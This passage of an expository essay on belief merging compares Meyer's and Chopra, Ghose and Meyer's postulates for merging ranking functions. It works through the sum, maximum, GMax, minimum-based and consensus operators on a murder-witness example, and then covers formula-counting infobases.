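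(Maj) is stronger than the majority postulate for belief bases, since the merged ranking must agree with the repeated source on every strict comparison, not only on what that source believes. No commutative operator can satisfy both (Arb) and (Maj). Suppose John finds v more plausible than w and Bill finds the opposite. By (Maj), merging enough copies of John's ranking with Bill's makes v more plausible than w. By (Arb), one copy is then enough. But the same argument with John and Bill swapped shows that merging one copy of each ranking makes w more plausible than v, which is a contradiction.

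The sum satisfies (Maj), and the maximum satisfies (Arb). GMax satisfies neither, so Meyer does not count it as an arbitration operator, although Konieczny and Pino Pérez do.

### May the result side with one source?

The fairness postulate, KP4, requires that when two sources conflict, the merged result not imply what either of them believes. Adding John's ranks to the first Bill's ranks violates KP4, because the police end up believing that world 11 is actual, which implies John's belief in the orange coat.

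Meyer rejects KP4 for rankings. He argues that one source may find all of another's favoured worlds so implausible that the result should exclude them all. Suppose Bill slightly favours a dark coat over an orange one, giving orange rank 1, while John, who stood next to the murderer, gives dark rank 20. Under KP4, the police could not conclude that the coat was orange.

This problem does not arise when an operator computes the degrees from distances. The distance from John's belief base to Bill's is the same as the distance from Bill's to John's, so the two men must find each other's beliefs equally far-fetched. Ranks need not be symmetrical. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, note that the only operators known to satisfy IC4, the later form of the postulate, are defined by distances. They drop IC4 from their own theory of merging, which covers rankings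 as well as plain orderings.

In their example, Anne and Bob must choose one of four paths for a journey. Anne likes path 1 best, then path 2, path 3 and path 4. Bob prefers path 4 and finds the others equally good. Counting the steps down each person's ordering gives the following ranks.

| Path | Anne | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

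Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez consider path 1 the natural compromise, because it is Anne's favourite and not so bad for Bob, whereas path 4 is very far from what Anne wants. Fairness would exclude choosing path 1. The example concerns wishes, but the same ranks could describe two witnesses who disagree about which path a thief took.

A defender of fairness can reply that this argument assumes a common scale. If John's 20 and Bill's 1 express the same conviction in different units, siding with John is the favouritism that KP4 was meant to prevent. This reply works when nobody knows how the sources' scales compare. When the scales match, (Comm) already provides a form of equal treatment. If John and Bill had exchanged rankings, the police would have sided with Bill, so the result depends on how strong the opinions are, not on who holds them.

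### Must one more witness break a tie?

Meyer also finds the sixth postulate, KP6, too strong, because several operators he finds reasonable violate it. KP6 says that if two groups' results both leave some world open, the result for the combined group must leave open only worlds that both results leave open. A defender of KP6 can answer that the violations count against the operators. Konieczny and Pino Pérez remark that some of Meyer's operators are "quite far from IC merging operators".

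A more direct objection is that KP6 ignores how firm a dispute is. Suppose one expert gives a dark coat rank 5 and another gives an orange coat rank 5, so that together they favour neither colour. A third source gives a dark coat rank 1. KP6 requires the result to be an orange coat, just as it would if the two experts had known nothing. Taking the maximum of the ranks instead gives both colours rank 5 and leaves the dispute open.

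The likely reply is that two equally strong, independent pieces of evidence cancel out, so the third source's weak evidence decides. The sum gives this result, with 5 for orange and 6 for dark. As with strict arbitration, this holds only if the third source is independent of the others.

E6 is a weaker form of KP6. Suppose again that one police team's testimony leaves Jeff and Ed as suspects and the other's leaves Ed and Tom. KP6 requires the merged result to clear both Jeff and Tom. E6 requires it to clear only those whom both teams cleared, so Jeff and Tom may remain suspects. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that E6 and KP5 together guarantee the unanimity condition.

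Meyer's objections to KP4 and KP6 are independent. Dropping KP6 alone allows strict arbitration, since the maximum of Hamming distances satisfies (arb) and the other five postulates. The objection to KP4 therefore has to be supported by examples like John's 20 and Bill's 1.

### The conditions of 2006

Six years later, Chopra, Ghose and Meyer published a second list in *Social choice theory, belief merging, and strategy-proofness*. They wanted to compare merging with social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one. They assume that the sources have agreed on the highest rank any of them may use.

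| | Condition | Reason | In Meyer's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ0 | Δ(w) is no lower than the lowest rank that any source gives w. | Nothing justifies finding a world more plausible than every source does. | – |
| Δ1 | Δ(w) depends only on the ranks that the sources give w. | The ranks of other worlds are irrelevant. | – |
| Δ2 | For any number of sources, the operator can produce every rank from 0 to the highest one it produces. | An unused rank would have a special status for no reason. | – |
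| Δ3 | The order of the sources makes no difference. | All the sources are equally reliable. | (Comm) |
| Δ4 | If κᵢ(v) ≤ κᵢ(w) for every source i, then Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w). | As for E3. | E3 |
| Δ5 | If Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w), then κᵢ(v) ≤ κᵢ(w) for at least one source i. | As for E4. | E4 |
| Δ6 | A world to which every source gives rank k comes ahead of one to which every source gives at least k and some source gives more. | As for E2. | E2 |

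The new list makes commutativity compulsory and omits E5 and E6, which Meyer had already doubted. It also omits E1. Under the 2000 definition, a source believes everything true in all its worlds of rank 0, so a source with no such world has contradictory beliefs. Under the 2006 definition, a source believes everything true in all its lowest-ranked worlds, whatever their rank, so its beliefs are always consistent. Neither list has a counterpart to KP4 or KP6.

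The three added conditions concern the numerical ranks, not just the order of worlds. For example, doubling the sum of the ranks orders the worlds the same way as the sum does, but it violates Δ2 because it never produces an odd rank. Δ1 is the counterpart of a well-known condition on voting rules, which is relevant to whether sources share a common scale.

Δ0 implies that if every source gives a world the highest permitted rank, its merged rank must be at least as high, so merging can never produce a coarser scale than the sources used. Chopra and colleagues find this only partly welcome, conceding that information sometimes makes a scale coarser. For example, someone who has ranked one basketball team above another may learn something that makes her rank them equally. A realistic theory would need operators that allow for this.

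Chopra and colleagues also considered requiring that several copies of one ranking merge into that same ranking. They left this requirement out because merging by sum violates it, as summing two copies doubles the ranks.

### Why the two lists cannot be joined

No operator can satisfy every condition on both lists, because E1, Δ1 and Δ6 cannot all hold together. Suppose there are only two worlds, v and w. One source gives them ranks 0 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 0.

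| | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 0 |

1. Imagine that both sources had given w rank 0 and left the ranks of v as they are.
2. By Δ6, w would then come strictly ahead of v, so v would have a merged rank of at least 1.
3. By Δ1, the merged rank of v does not depend on the ranks of w. So v has a merged rank of at least 1 in the original case too.
4. The same argument with v and w exchanged shows that w also has a merged rank of at least 1.

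Neither world has rank 0, so E1 fails. Chopra and colleagues prove more generally that, given Δ0, Δ1 and Δ6, any world that the sources rank differently gets a merged rank higher than the lowest rank any source gives it.

The conflict comes from normalisation, the step that makes Meyer's operators satisfy E1. John and the first Bill give world 11 ranks 0 and 2, which add up to 2. This is the lowest total, so normalising subtracts 2 from every total and gives 11 rank 0. If John had given world 01 rank 0 instead of 3, the lowest total would have been 0, and 11 would have had rank 2. The normalised rank of 11 so depends on the rank of another world, which violates Δ1.

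E1 assumes that only the differences between ranks matter, in which case subtracting the same number from every rank is harmless. Δ0 and Δ1 treat a rank as meaningful by itself. In the murder case with three suspects, one source gave Jeff, Tom and Ed ranks 0, 5 and 20, and the other gave them 20, 5 and 0. Tom's total of 10 respects Δ0, but normalisation subtracts 10 from every total and gives him rank 0, although neither source put him below 5.

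Normalising the final result of an operator from the 2006 list can thus make the operator satisfy E1 to E4. The order of the worlds stays the same, but Δ1 no longer holds.

Chopra and colleagues say they intend ranks only as markers of relative distance, but their conditions allow an operator whose result depends on more than that. Suppose Bill adds 2 to each of his ranks, so that they become 4, 7, 2 and 5. The distances between his worlds have not changed, and the sum gives the same merged beliefs as before. But the maximum of his ranks and John's, which satisfies all seven conditions, changes from 2, 5, 3 and 3 to 4, 7, 3 and 5. The lowest-ranked world is now 01 instead of 11, and the police arrest Ed instead of Jeff. Spohn's ranking functions avoid this problem because every source must give some world rank 0.

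### When unanimity is reasonable

Both lists include the unanimity condition, but the two doctors who share a starting opinion are a counterexample if we apply it to their final rankings. Each doctor rejects the disease, but their two tests together support it. E2 and E4 both require the merged ranking to make the absence of the disease strictly more plausible, while E3 allows a tie but does not allow the disease to be more plausible.

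The condition works better on rankings that each represent a separate body of evidence. The doctors' case then has three inputs: the rarity of the disease, which counts against it, and the two test results, which count in its favour. These inputs are not unanimous, so E4 does not apply.

Delgrande and colleagues distinguish two uses of a plausibility ordering. It can represent background knowledge about what is normally true, which a person uses to draw conclusions about a particular case. It can also represent uncertain evidence about that case, and then it makes sense to merge it with other evidence. Here, a doctor's final ranking mixes background knowledge that the disease is rare with evidence about this patient from the test results.

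If the bodies of evidence are independent, adding their ranks is the right way to combine them. Addition always satisfies the unanimity condition, because when every source gives w a lower rank than v, the total for w is also lower.

The condition can fail without independence, even for pure evidence. Suppose a building has an alarm in each wing. A fire normally sets off the alarm in its own wing, while a power surge sets off both. Before hearing anything, two guards have no opinion about whether there is a fire and share these ranks.

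| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Only the east alarm rings | 0 | 2 |
| Only the west alarm rings | 0 | 2 |
| Both alarms ring | 3 | 1 |
| Neither alarm rings | 3 | 0 |

One guard hears the east alarm and can't tell whether the west one is ringing. This guard gives fire rank 0 and no fire rank 1, the lower of its ranks in those two cases, 2 and 1. The other guard hears only the west alarm and assigns the same ranks, so both believe with firmness 1 that there is a fire. But someone who knew that both alarms were ringing would believe with firmness 2 that there was no fire.

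The purpose of merging also matters. Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguish a synthetic view, on which the result should represent the sources' information as well as possible, from an epistemic view, on which it should identify the true state of the world. On the synthetic view, unanimity is reasonable even for the doctors' final rankings. If a hospital surveyed its doctors and reported that they believed the patient had the disease, it would misreport their beliefs, even though the patient probably does have it.

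## The main operators compared on one example

Two operators can both satisfy Meyer's four basic conditions and still lead the police to different conclusions. Suppose three witnesses, A, B and C, assign these ranks to the four worlds of the murder case:

| World | Coat | Car | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | orange | pink Mercedes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | orange | other | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | dark | pink Mercedes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
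| 00 | dark | other | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A and B believe that the coat was orange and the car was a pink Mercedes. C agrees about the car but believes the coat was dark. All three find 10 and 01 more plausible than 00, so an operator that satisfies the unanimity condition must rank both ahead of 00. A and C disagree about every other pair of worlds, and the choice of operator matters for those pairs.

Each of Meyer's operators first assigns every world a number based on the ranks the sources gave it, then normalises these numbers.

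### The sum

The totals for 11, 10, 01 and 00 are 3, 4, 4 and 8. Subtracting 3 from each gives 0, 1, 1 and 5, so the police believe that the coat was orange and the car was a pink Mercedes, each with firmness 1.

Chopra and colleagues call the sum neutral, meaning neither credulous nor sceptical. Suppose no source may use a rank above 2, and one source gives a world rank 0 while another gives it rank 2. The sum is 2, the same number as the sceptical method of taking the higher rank gives, but it is only halfway up the merged scale because two sources can produce totals of up to 4.

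Meyer's refined sum breaks the tie between 10 and 01 in favour of the world with the smaller total pairwise difference. For 10, the differences are 1 between A and B, 0 between A and C, and 1 between B and C, which add up to 2. For 01, they are 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 4, so the refined sum puts 10 ahead.

To turn this order into ranks, Meyer lists every combination of ranks that the sources could give a world, from best to worst, and numbers the list from 0. Three sources using ranks from 0 to 3 can produce twenty combinations, if we ignore which source gave which rank. In the refined sum's list, the combinations for 11, 10, 01 and 00 are numbered 6, 7, 8 and 18. Subtracting 6 gives the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 12.

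### The maximum and the ordered maximum

The highest ranks that any witness gives 11, 10, 01 and 00 are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Subtracting 2 gives 1, 0, 0 and 1. The police believe that either 10 or 01 is the actual world, so they think exactly one of the claims, "orange coat" and "pink Mercedes", is true.

Chopra and colleagues call this operator sceptical because it uses the least favourable assessment of each world. C's rank of 3 alone excludes world 11, even though the other two witnesses find it the most plausible.

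GMax, the ordered maximum, also uses the lower ranks to break ties. Each world's ranks, from highest to lowest, are:

- 10: 2, 1, 1
- 01: 2, 2, 0
- 11: 3, 0, 0
- 00: 3, 3, 2

Worlds 10 and 01 tie on their highest rank, and 10 comes ahead because its second-highest rank is 1, while that of 01 is 2. Meyer's list of rank combinations for GMax begins 000, 100, 110, 111, 200, 210, 211, 220. Counting from 0, the combinations for 10, 01, 11 and 00 are at positions 6, 7, 10 and 18. Normalisation subtracts 6 from each position, which gives these worlds ranks 0, 1, 4 and 12.

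The police now believe that the murderer left in some other car, although all three witnesses believe it was a pink Mercedes. This does not violate Meyer's unanimity condition, because that condition concerns pairs of worlds. Each witness finds some Mercedes world more plausible than world 10, but it is not the same Mercedes world for all three.

### The minimum-based operator

Meyer's next operator assigns each world a number based on the lowest rank that any source gives it. The number is twice that rank if all the sources give the world the same rank, and twice that rank plus 1 otherwise.

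| World | Ranks | Lowest | Do all agree? | Number | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | no | 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | no | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| 01 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | no | 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 00 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | no | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 | 4 |

The police believe in the Mercedes with firmness 2 and have no opinion about the coat.

Doubling leaves room between the levels. Worlds that every source ranks 0 come first, followed by worlds that only some sources rank 0. Worlds that every source ranks 1 come next, then any others whose lowest rank is 1, and so on. Chopra and colleagues call the operator credulous because one source's approval is enough to make a world plausible.

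They also define a version without the doubling, in which a disputed world gets its lowest rank plus 1. This version gives every world the lowest rank that their conditions allow. In this example the worlds get 1, 2, 1 and 3, and the resulting beliefs are the same. But if B had given 10 rank 1 instead of 2, all three witnesses would agree on 10. The first version would then give it 2, behind 11 and 01, while the second would give it 1, level with them.

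Meyer's minimum-based operator builds on the method in *Arbitration (or how to merge knowledge bases)*, which revises each source's beliefs by the other's. That method is meant for two conflicting sources when there is no reason to consider either completely unreliable. Meyer's operator keeps more worlds than this method. For John's and Bill's original belief bases, with Hamming distances as ranks, the earlier method keeps 11 and 01, so the police still believe in the Mercedes. Meyer's operator also keeps 10, because it is one of the worlds John finds most plausible, and the police lose that belief.

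The refined minimum-based operator avoids this loss. It arranges each world's ranks from lowest to highest and compares the lists in dictionary order, as GMin does with distances. For John and Bill it leaves 11 and 01. For A, B and C, the lists are:

- 11: 0, 0, 3
- 01: 0, 2, 2
- 10: 1, 1, 2
- 00: 2, 3, 3

It therefore selects 11. Meyer's list of combinations gives 11, 10, 01 and 00 the numbers 3, 11, 7 and 18. Subtracting 3 from each normalises them to 0, 8, 4 and 15.

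In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2009) connect GMin to quota operators, which keep every world that satisfies at least a given number of belief bases. Since A and B believe 11 and C believes 01, a quota of one keeps both worlds, as the minimum-based operator does, and a quota of two keeps only 11. GMin refines every quota operator because it first ranks worlds by how many bases they satisfy and uses the remaining distances only to break ties.

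### What the refined numbers mean

The refined operators' ranks are places in a list, so the gaps between them do not measure evidence. GMax puts 11 three places behind 01 only because the list has two other combinations between them, 221 and 222, which the witnesses gave to no world.

These gaps can also change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose A gives 00 rank 4 instead of 3. The refined minimum-based operator's list now includes combinations containing a 4, some of which come between those for 11 and 01. The gap between these two worlds grows from 4 to 6, so the police believe more firmly in the orange coat, although nobody has changed their opinion of either world. The order of the merged worlds has a clear meaning, but the gaps are not reliable degrees of belief for later reasoning.

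### Valuing agreement above everything else

Meyer also tried operators that treat a world as more plausible the more closely the sources agree on its rank, whatever that rank is. The simplest, the consensus operator, uses only the sum of the pairwise differences between the sources' ranks for that world.

| World | A and B | A and C | B and C | Sum | Level | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
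| 11 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The possible sums 0, 2, 4 and 6 become levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Worlds 10 and 00 tie for first place, although every witness finds 00 less plausible than 10. In both worlds the murderer left in another car, so the police now reject the one thing all three witnesses agree on.

The tie violates E4, because the merged ranking may make 00 at least as plausible as 10 only if some witness does, and none does. The operator also violates E3, because every witness finds 01 more plausible than 00, yet the merged ranking puts 00 strictly ahead. It violates E2 as well, because a world that every witness ranks 0 ties with one that every witness ranks 3.

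A refined version breaks ties with the same dictionary order as the refined minimum-based operator. This puts 10 ahead of 00 and repairs E2, but leaves 00 ahead of 01. Meyer rejects both versions because they put too much weight on agreement and too little on the ranks.

The next table gives the normalised results of all eight operators.

| Operator | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 | Most plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
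| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Refined sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 and 01 |
| GMax | 4 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Minimum-based | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 11 and 01 |
| Refined minimum-based | 0 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Consensus | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 and 00 |
| Refined consensus | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

### Repeating one witness

Now suppose that a fourth witness gives exactly the same ranks as C.

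| World | A, B, C, C | Sum | Maximum | GMax list | Minimum-based | Refined minimum list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 |
| 10 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 01 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 00 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10 | 3 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |

Under the sum, the most plausible world changes from 11 to 01, so the police now believe that the coat was dark. Meyer's majority condition, (Maj), requires that, with enough copies of C, the merged result agrees with C on every strict comparison, not just the one for first place. C's order, from most to least plausible, is 01, 10, 00, 11. The sum reproduces it once there are seven copies, with totals of 4, 10, 20 and 21 respectively. With six copies, 00 and 11 still tie at 18.

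The maximum and the minimum-based operator give the same numbers as before and would do so even with a hundred copies of C, as the arbitration condition (Arb) requires. This stability has a serious drawback for the minimum-based operator. Even if a hundred more witnesses agreed with A, 11 and 01 would stay tied, because C would still give 01 rank 0.

GMax violates both conditions. C never prevails, however many copies of it there are, because the second-highest rank is always 1 for 10 and 2 for 01, which keeps 10 in first place. (Arb) requires the merged ranks to stay the same, but they change from 4, 0, 1 and 12 to 17, 0, 1 and 22.

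Like the sum, the refined minimum-based operator moves to 01, because 11 and 01 now both have two zeros and the next-lowest rank is 3 for 11 but 2 for 01. However, it does not satisfy (Maj). Although C finds 10 more plausible than 11, no number of copies of C can put 10 ahead of 11, because A and B give 11 rank 0 and no source gives 10 rank 0.

*On Egalitarian Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) nevertheless lists GMin as a majority operator for belief bases. It uses the weaker majority postulate, which concerns only the merged beliefs. Without a constraint, enough copies of a single base prevail under GMin, because each copy adds a zero to the list of each of that base's models.

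With a constraint, however, GMin can violate even this weaker postulate. Suppose the optimist predicts that shares A and B will both rise, the pessimist predicts that both will fall, and it is already certain that B will fall. The only permitted worlds are 10, in which A rises, and 00, in which A falls. The optimist's distances from them are 1 and 2, and the pessimist's are 1 and 0. An optimist alone would choose 10. But when one pessimist is added, the list of distances for 10 contains only 1s, while the list for 00 begins with 0. GMin therefore selects 00 however many optimists there are, so it is not a majority operator under every constraint.

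### Which operator satisfies which condition

Meyer reports the following results. E1 to E4 are his basic conditions, and E5 and E6 extend two of them to groups. Under the postulate KP6, one more source breaks a tie. All the operators are commutative.

| Operator | E1–E4 | E5 and E6 | KP6 | (Arb) | (Maj) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Refined sum | yes | no | no | no | yes |
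| Maximum | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| GMax | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minimum-based | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Refined minimum-based | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Consensus, both versions | not E3 or E4 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

One entry is wrong because the minimum-based operator violates E6. Suppose two police teams each interview two witnesses, who rank worlds v and w as follows.

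| World | First team's ranks | Merged number | Second team's ranks | Merged number | All four ranks | Merged number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| w | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |

Each team's merged ranking makes v strictly more plausible than w, but v and w tie when we merge all four witnesses' rankings. E6 forbids this, since w can be at least as plausible as v overall only if it is at least as plausible for one of the teams. Normalisation makes no difference, because it lowers the ranks of v and w by the same amount. The operator makes v more plausible when the witnesses being merged agree on its rank. The witnesses within each team agree, but the two teams give v different ranks, so v loses this advantage when all four are merged.

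Meyer's own doubt about E6 rested on the refined sum, and the minimum-based operator gives a second reason for it.

Meyer also says that none of his operators satisfies the fairness postulate, KP4, which rules out results that favor one of two conflicting sources. For the minimum-based operator, this is true only because his definition allows a source to give no world rank 0, which makes its beliefs contradictory. If both sources have ranking functions in Spohn's sense and their beliefs conflict, the operator keeps every world that either source ranks 0. The result then implies neither source's beliefs, so KP4 holds.

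### Which operator deserves the name of arbitration?

Meyer agrees with Konieczny and Pino Pérez about what the maximum and GMax do, but they classify the two operators differently. Meyer calls the maximum an arbitration operator and says GMax is not one, while Konieczny and Pino Pérez call GMax an arbitration operator and the maximum only a "quasi-merging" operator.

For Meyer, arbitration means that repeating an opinion changes nothing. This only partly fits Revesz's original idea of treating an opinion as one voice among others, because another voice can still add to a count. Konieczny and Pino Pérez instead require the result to favour the median possibility when two sources support opposing possibilities.

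The maximum passes their test too. Suppose that one source finds w more plausible than w′, the other finds w more plausible than w″, and w′ and w″ have the same highest rank, M. The first source gives w a lower rank than w′, and the second gives w a lower rank than w″. Since neither source gives w′ or w″ a rank above M, both ranks for w are below M, so w comes ahead of w′ and w″, as the test requires.

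The maximum thus arbitrates in both senses, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez exclude it only because it violates KP6, their general condition on merging. The dispute over the word "arbitration" is about whether an extra source must break a tie. GMax is therefore better when sources are independent, and the maximum is better when some might be copies. Meyer's usage seems preferable to me for questions of fact, because it names the one property that protects against duplicates.

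There is also a fairness argument for GMax. Everaere and colleagues adapt Sen–Hammond equity, a principle from welfare economics. It says that if two outcomes differ for only two people, and the same person is worse off in both, the outcome that is better for that person should be at least as good overall. In merging, a source is worse off if it is further from the merged result. Suppose that one source is at distances 0 and 2 from worlds v and w, and another is at distances 4 and 3. The second source is worse off in both worlds but less so in w, so w should rank at least as high as v. Summing the distances ranks v first, with 4 against 5, while GMax ranks w first.

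Everaere and colleagues find that, among distance-based operators, mainly those using GMax satisfy this principle. The plain maximum also satisfies it, so equity is no reason to deny that the maximum counts as arbitration. There is also little reason to apply the principle to testimony, since a witness is not made worse off when the police conclude that she was mistaken.

### Choosing an operator

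The police should use the sum if the witnesses are independent, their ranks share a common scale, and the question is one of fact. It is the only one of these operators that adds up the evidence against each world. Here it favours an orange coat and a pink Mercedes by a margin of only 1. The refined sum is harder to justify because, if ranks measure independent evidence, 1, 2 and 1 amount to the same total evidence as 2, 2 and 0, and the tie between 10 and 01 is correct.

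Everaere and colleagues argue in their 2014 paper that majority operators are suited to finding the truth, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. According to this theorem, if independent people are each more likely to be right than wrong about a yes-or-no question, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. With three people who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. The maximum and the minimum-based operator cannot benefit in this way because they ignore how many people hold each view.

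The maximum is useful when the sources may have copied from one another and nobody can find out whether they did, as with databases that share unrecorded suppliers. In that case, C's second statement should not shift the police's belief from Jeff to Ed. But if one source gives a world an exaggerated rank, the maximum can exclude that world even when every other source favours it.

The minimum-based operator suits cases in which at least one source is probably right about everything, but nobody knows which. It would also suit the doctors who propose different treatments. It returns a shortlist of the worlds that the sources consider most plausible. The list cannot get shorter when more witnesses support one of the worlds on it.

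The refined minimum-based operator does take such support into account. If each witness has an even chance of having seen everything clearly, and otherwise names one of the four worlds at random, then each names the actual world with probability 0.625 and each of the other worlds with probability 0.125. Two witnesses name 11 and one names 01, so the testimony is five times as likely if 11 is actual as if 01 is. It is twenty-five times as likely if 11 is actual as if 10 is, because nobody names 10. Under these assumptions, GMax selects one of the two least likely worlds.

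GMax is better suited to wishes than to testimony. If A, B and C were neighbours and the ranks measured how much they disliked four building plans, 10 would be a sensible choice, since nobody dislikes it by more than 2 and only one person dislikes it that much. Everaere and colleagues also recommend egalitarian operators for summarising a group's opinions, where the result need not be true. But the summary can contain a belief that nobody in the group holds, such as that the murderer left in another car. If that is unacceptable, the 2009 paper's quota operators and GMin are better because, when there is no constraint, they select only worlds that at least one source considers possible. Quota operators are also easier to compute than GMin.

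The consensus operators suit none of these purposes, but the sum of the pairwise differences is still a useful measure of disagreement. The witnesses differ most about world 11, which A and B rank 0 and C ranks 3, so the police should ask C why it seems so implausible.

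## Rankings built from formulas

The operators in the last comparison need a rank for every world, but a witness's statement to the police consists of sentences. Meyer's 2000 paper ends with a method that produces ranks by counting sentences.

### Counting false statements

An infobase is a finite list of formulas representing a source's beliefs. We assume the source obtained each formula independently of the others. To rank a world, we count the formulas that are false in it, then normalise the counts so that the best world has rank 0, even if the formulas contradict one another.

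The list [¬p, q], where ¬p means "the coat was dark" and q means "the car was a pink Mercedes", gives worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 the ranks 1, 2, 0 and 1. These ranks equal the Hamming distances from Bill's belief base but, unlike those distances, do not depend on which statements count as atoms. An expert who thinks about share A and about whether two shares move together can list a statement about each, whatever atoms the programmer chose.

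A list can also include a formula several times, once for each independent reason the source has to believe it. Two such lists reproduce the ranks of the two Bills, the one who saw the car and the one who inferred it from the coat.

| World | Coat | Car | First Bill: ¬p twice, q three times | Second Bill: ¬p twice, ¬p → q three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | orange | pink Mercedes | 2 | 2 |
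| 10 | orange | other | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| 01 | dark | pink Mercedes | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | dark | other | 3 | 3 |

The second Bill's conditional, "if the coat was dark, the car was a pink Mercedes", is true whenever the coat was orange, so it does not count against world 10.

Every ranking function can be produced by some infobase. For each world, we take the formula that is false only there and list it as many times as the world's rank. A world's rank is then the number of listed formulas that are false there, so it has a definite meaning, much as ranks did when Huber counted minimally reliable passers-by. The weakness is also similar, because every formula on the list counts equally. A glimpse of the coat weighs as much as a long look unless someone decides how many times to list the formula from the long look.

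### Joining the lists

Meyer points out that adding the rankings of several infobases gives the same result as joining their lists of formulas end to end and ranking the worlds by the joint list. For two lists, let f₁(w) and f₂(w) be the numbers of formulas on each that are false in world w, and let m₁ and m₂ be the lowest values of f₁ and f₂ across all worlds. The two ranks of w are f₁(w) − m₁ and f₂(w) − m₂, which add up to f₁(w) + f₂(w) − (m₁ + m₂). On the joint list, f₁(w) + f₂(w) formulas are false in w. The two totals differ by m₁ + m₂ for every world, so normalisation removes the difference.

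Joining lists resembles the early method of putting all the sentences into one set, but a list keeps duplicates. The four vaccine experts supply the lists [a, b], [a, b], [d, ¬a] and [a, b → c]. If all four vaccines are effective, only ¬a is false. Every other world makes at least two entries false, and those in which A is ineffective make at least three false. The merged belief is therefore that all four vaccines are effective. The belief in A has firmness 2, whereas the early method left A undecided.

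However, a joint list does not record which source gave which formula, so one witness with three reasons for a dark coat outweighs two witnesses with one reason each for an orange coat. Konieczny, Lang and Marquis (2004), in *DA2 merging operators*, therefore first combine the formulas within each source and then combine the sources, possibly by a different rule. Counting each source's false formulas and then adding the counts gives the same merged beliefs as Meyer's joint list. If the first step instead records only whether a source has any false formulas, the sum is the number of mistaken sources, and the witness with three reasons counts only once.

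### Two wordings of the same forecasts

The example of the two financial experts shows how much the wording matters. One expects shares A and B to rise, and the other expects both to fall. Each expert's list can include the forecast as two formulas, one for each share, or as a single formula covering both.

| World | [a, b] | [¬a, ¬b] | Sum | Maximum | [a ∧ b] | [¬a ∧ ¬b] | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
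| 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 00 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When each source has two formulas, the results are the same as with Hamming distances. The maximum selects the worlds in which exactly one share rises, and the sum leaves all four worlds tied. When each source has only one formula, the maximum leaves all four worlds tied, and the sum selects the two worlds in which both shares rise or neither does.

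Meyer finds it intuitive that each expert is right about exactly one share, and argues that this intuition depends on assuming that the shares perform independently. On this view, the two-formula lists express the forecasts best, and the maximum, GMax and the refined sum all give the intuitive answer.

But if the experts' mistakes are independent, the tie is correct, as the earlier calculation for these experts showed, so the plain sum gives the right result for the two-formula lists. It also gives the right result for the single formulas if each forecast is true or false as a whole, because the extreme worlds require one failed forecast and the mixed worlds require two. So the wording does carry information about independence, and the sum is the operator that uses it correctly.

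### Should wording matter?

Konieczny and colleagues defend the dependence on wording. They regard the formulas in a base as "distinct reasons to believe", so the comma between two formulas need not mean the same as "and".

This also lets a source that contradicts itself contribute. In one of their examples, adapted here to shares, an analyst says that A, B and C will rise but also that B will not rise if A does. This base has no models, so we cannot measure any world's distance from it. The other three analysts have the bases {a, b}, {¬a, ¬b} and {a, a → b}. Counting false formulas gives a total of 3 if all three shares rise and at least 4 otherwise. The client therefore believes that C will rise, which only the first analyst mentioned and nobody disputed.

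The drawback is that most of these operators violate IC3, which requires that wording not affect the result, and IC4, the fairness postulate. Suppose one witness's list is [p, q] and another's is [¬p]. The sum leaves the colour of the coat open. If a clerk adds p ∧ q to the first list, which already follows from what the witness said, the total for world 11 stays at 1 while the total for 01 rises from 1 to 2, so the police now believe the coat was orange. The method relies on someone having checked that the entries are independent, and the list doesn't show whether anyone did.

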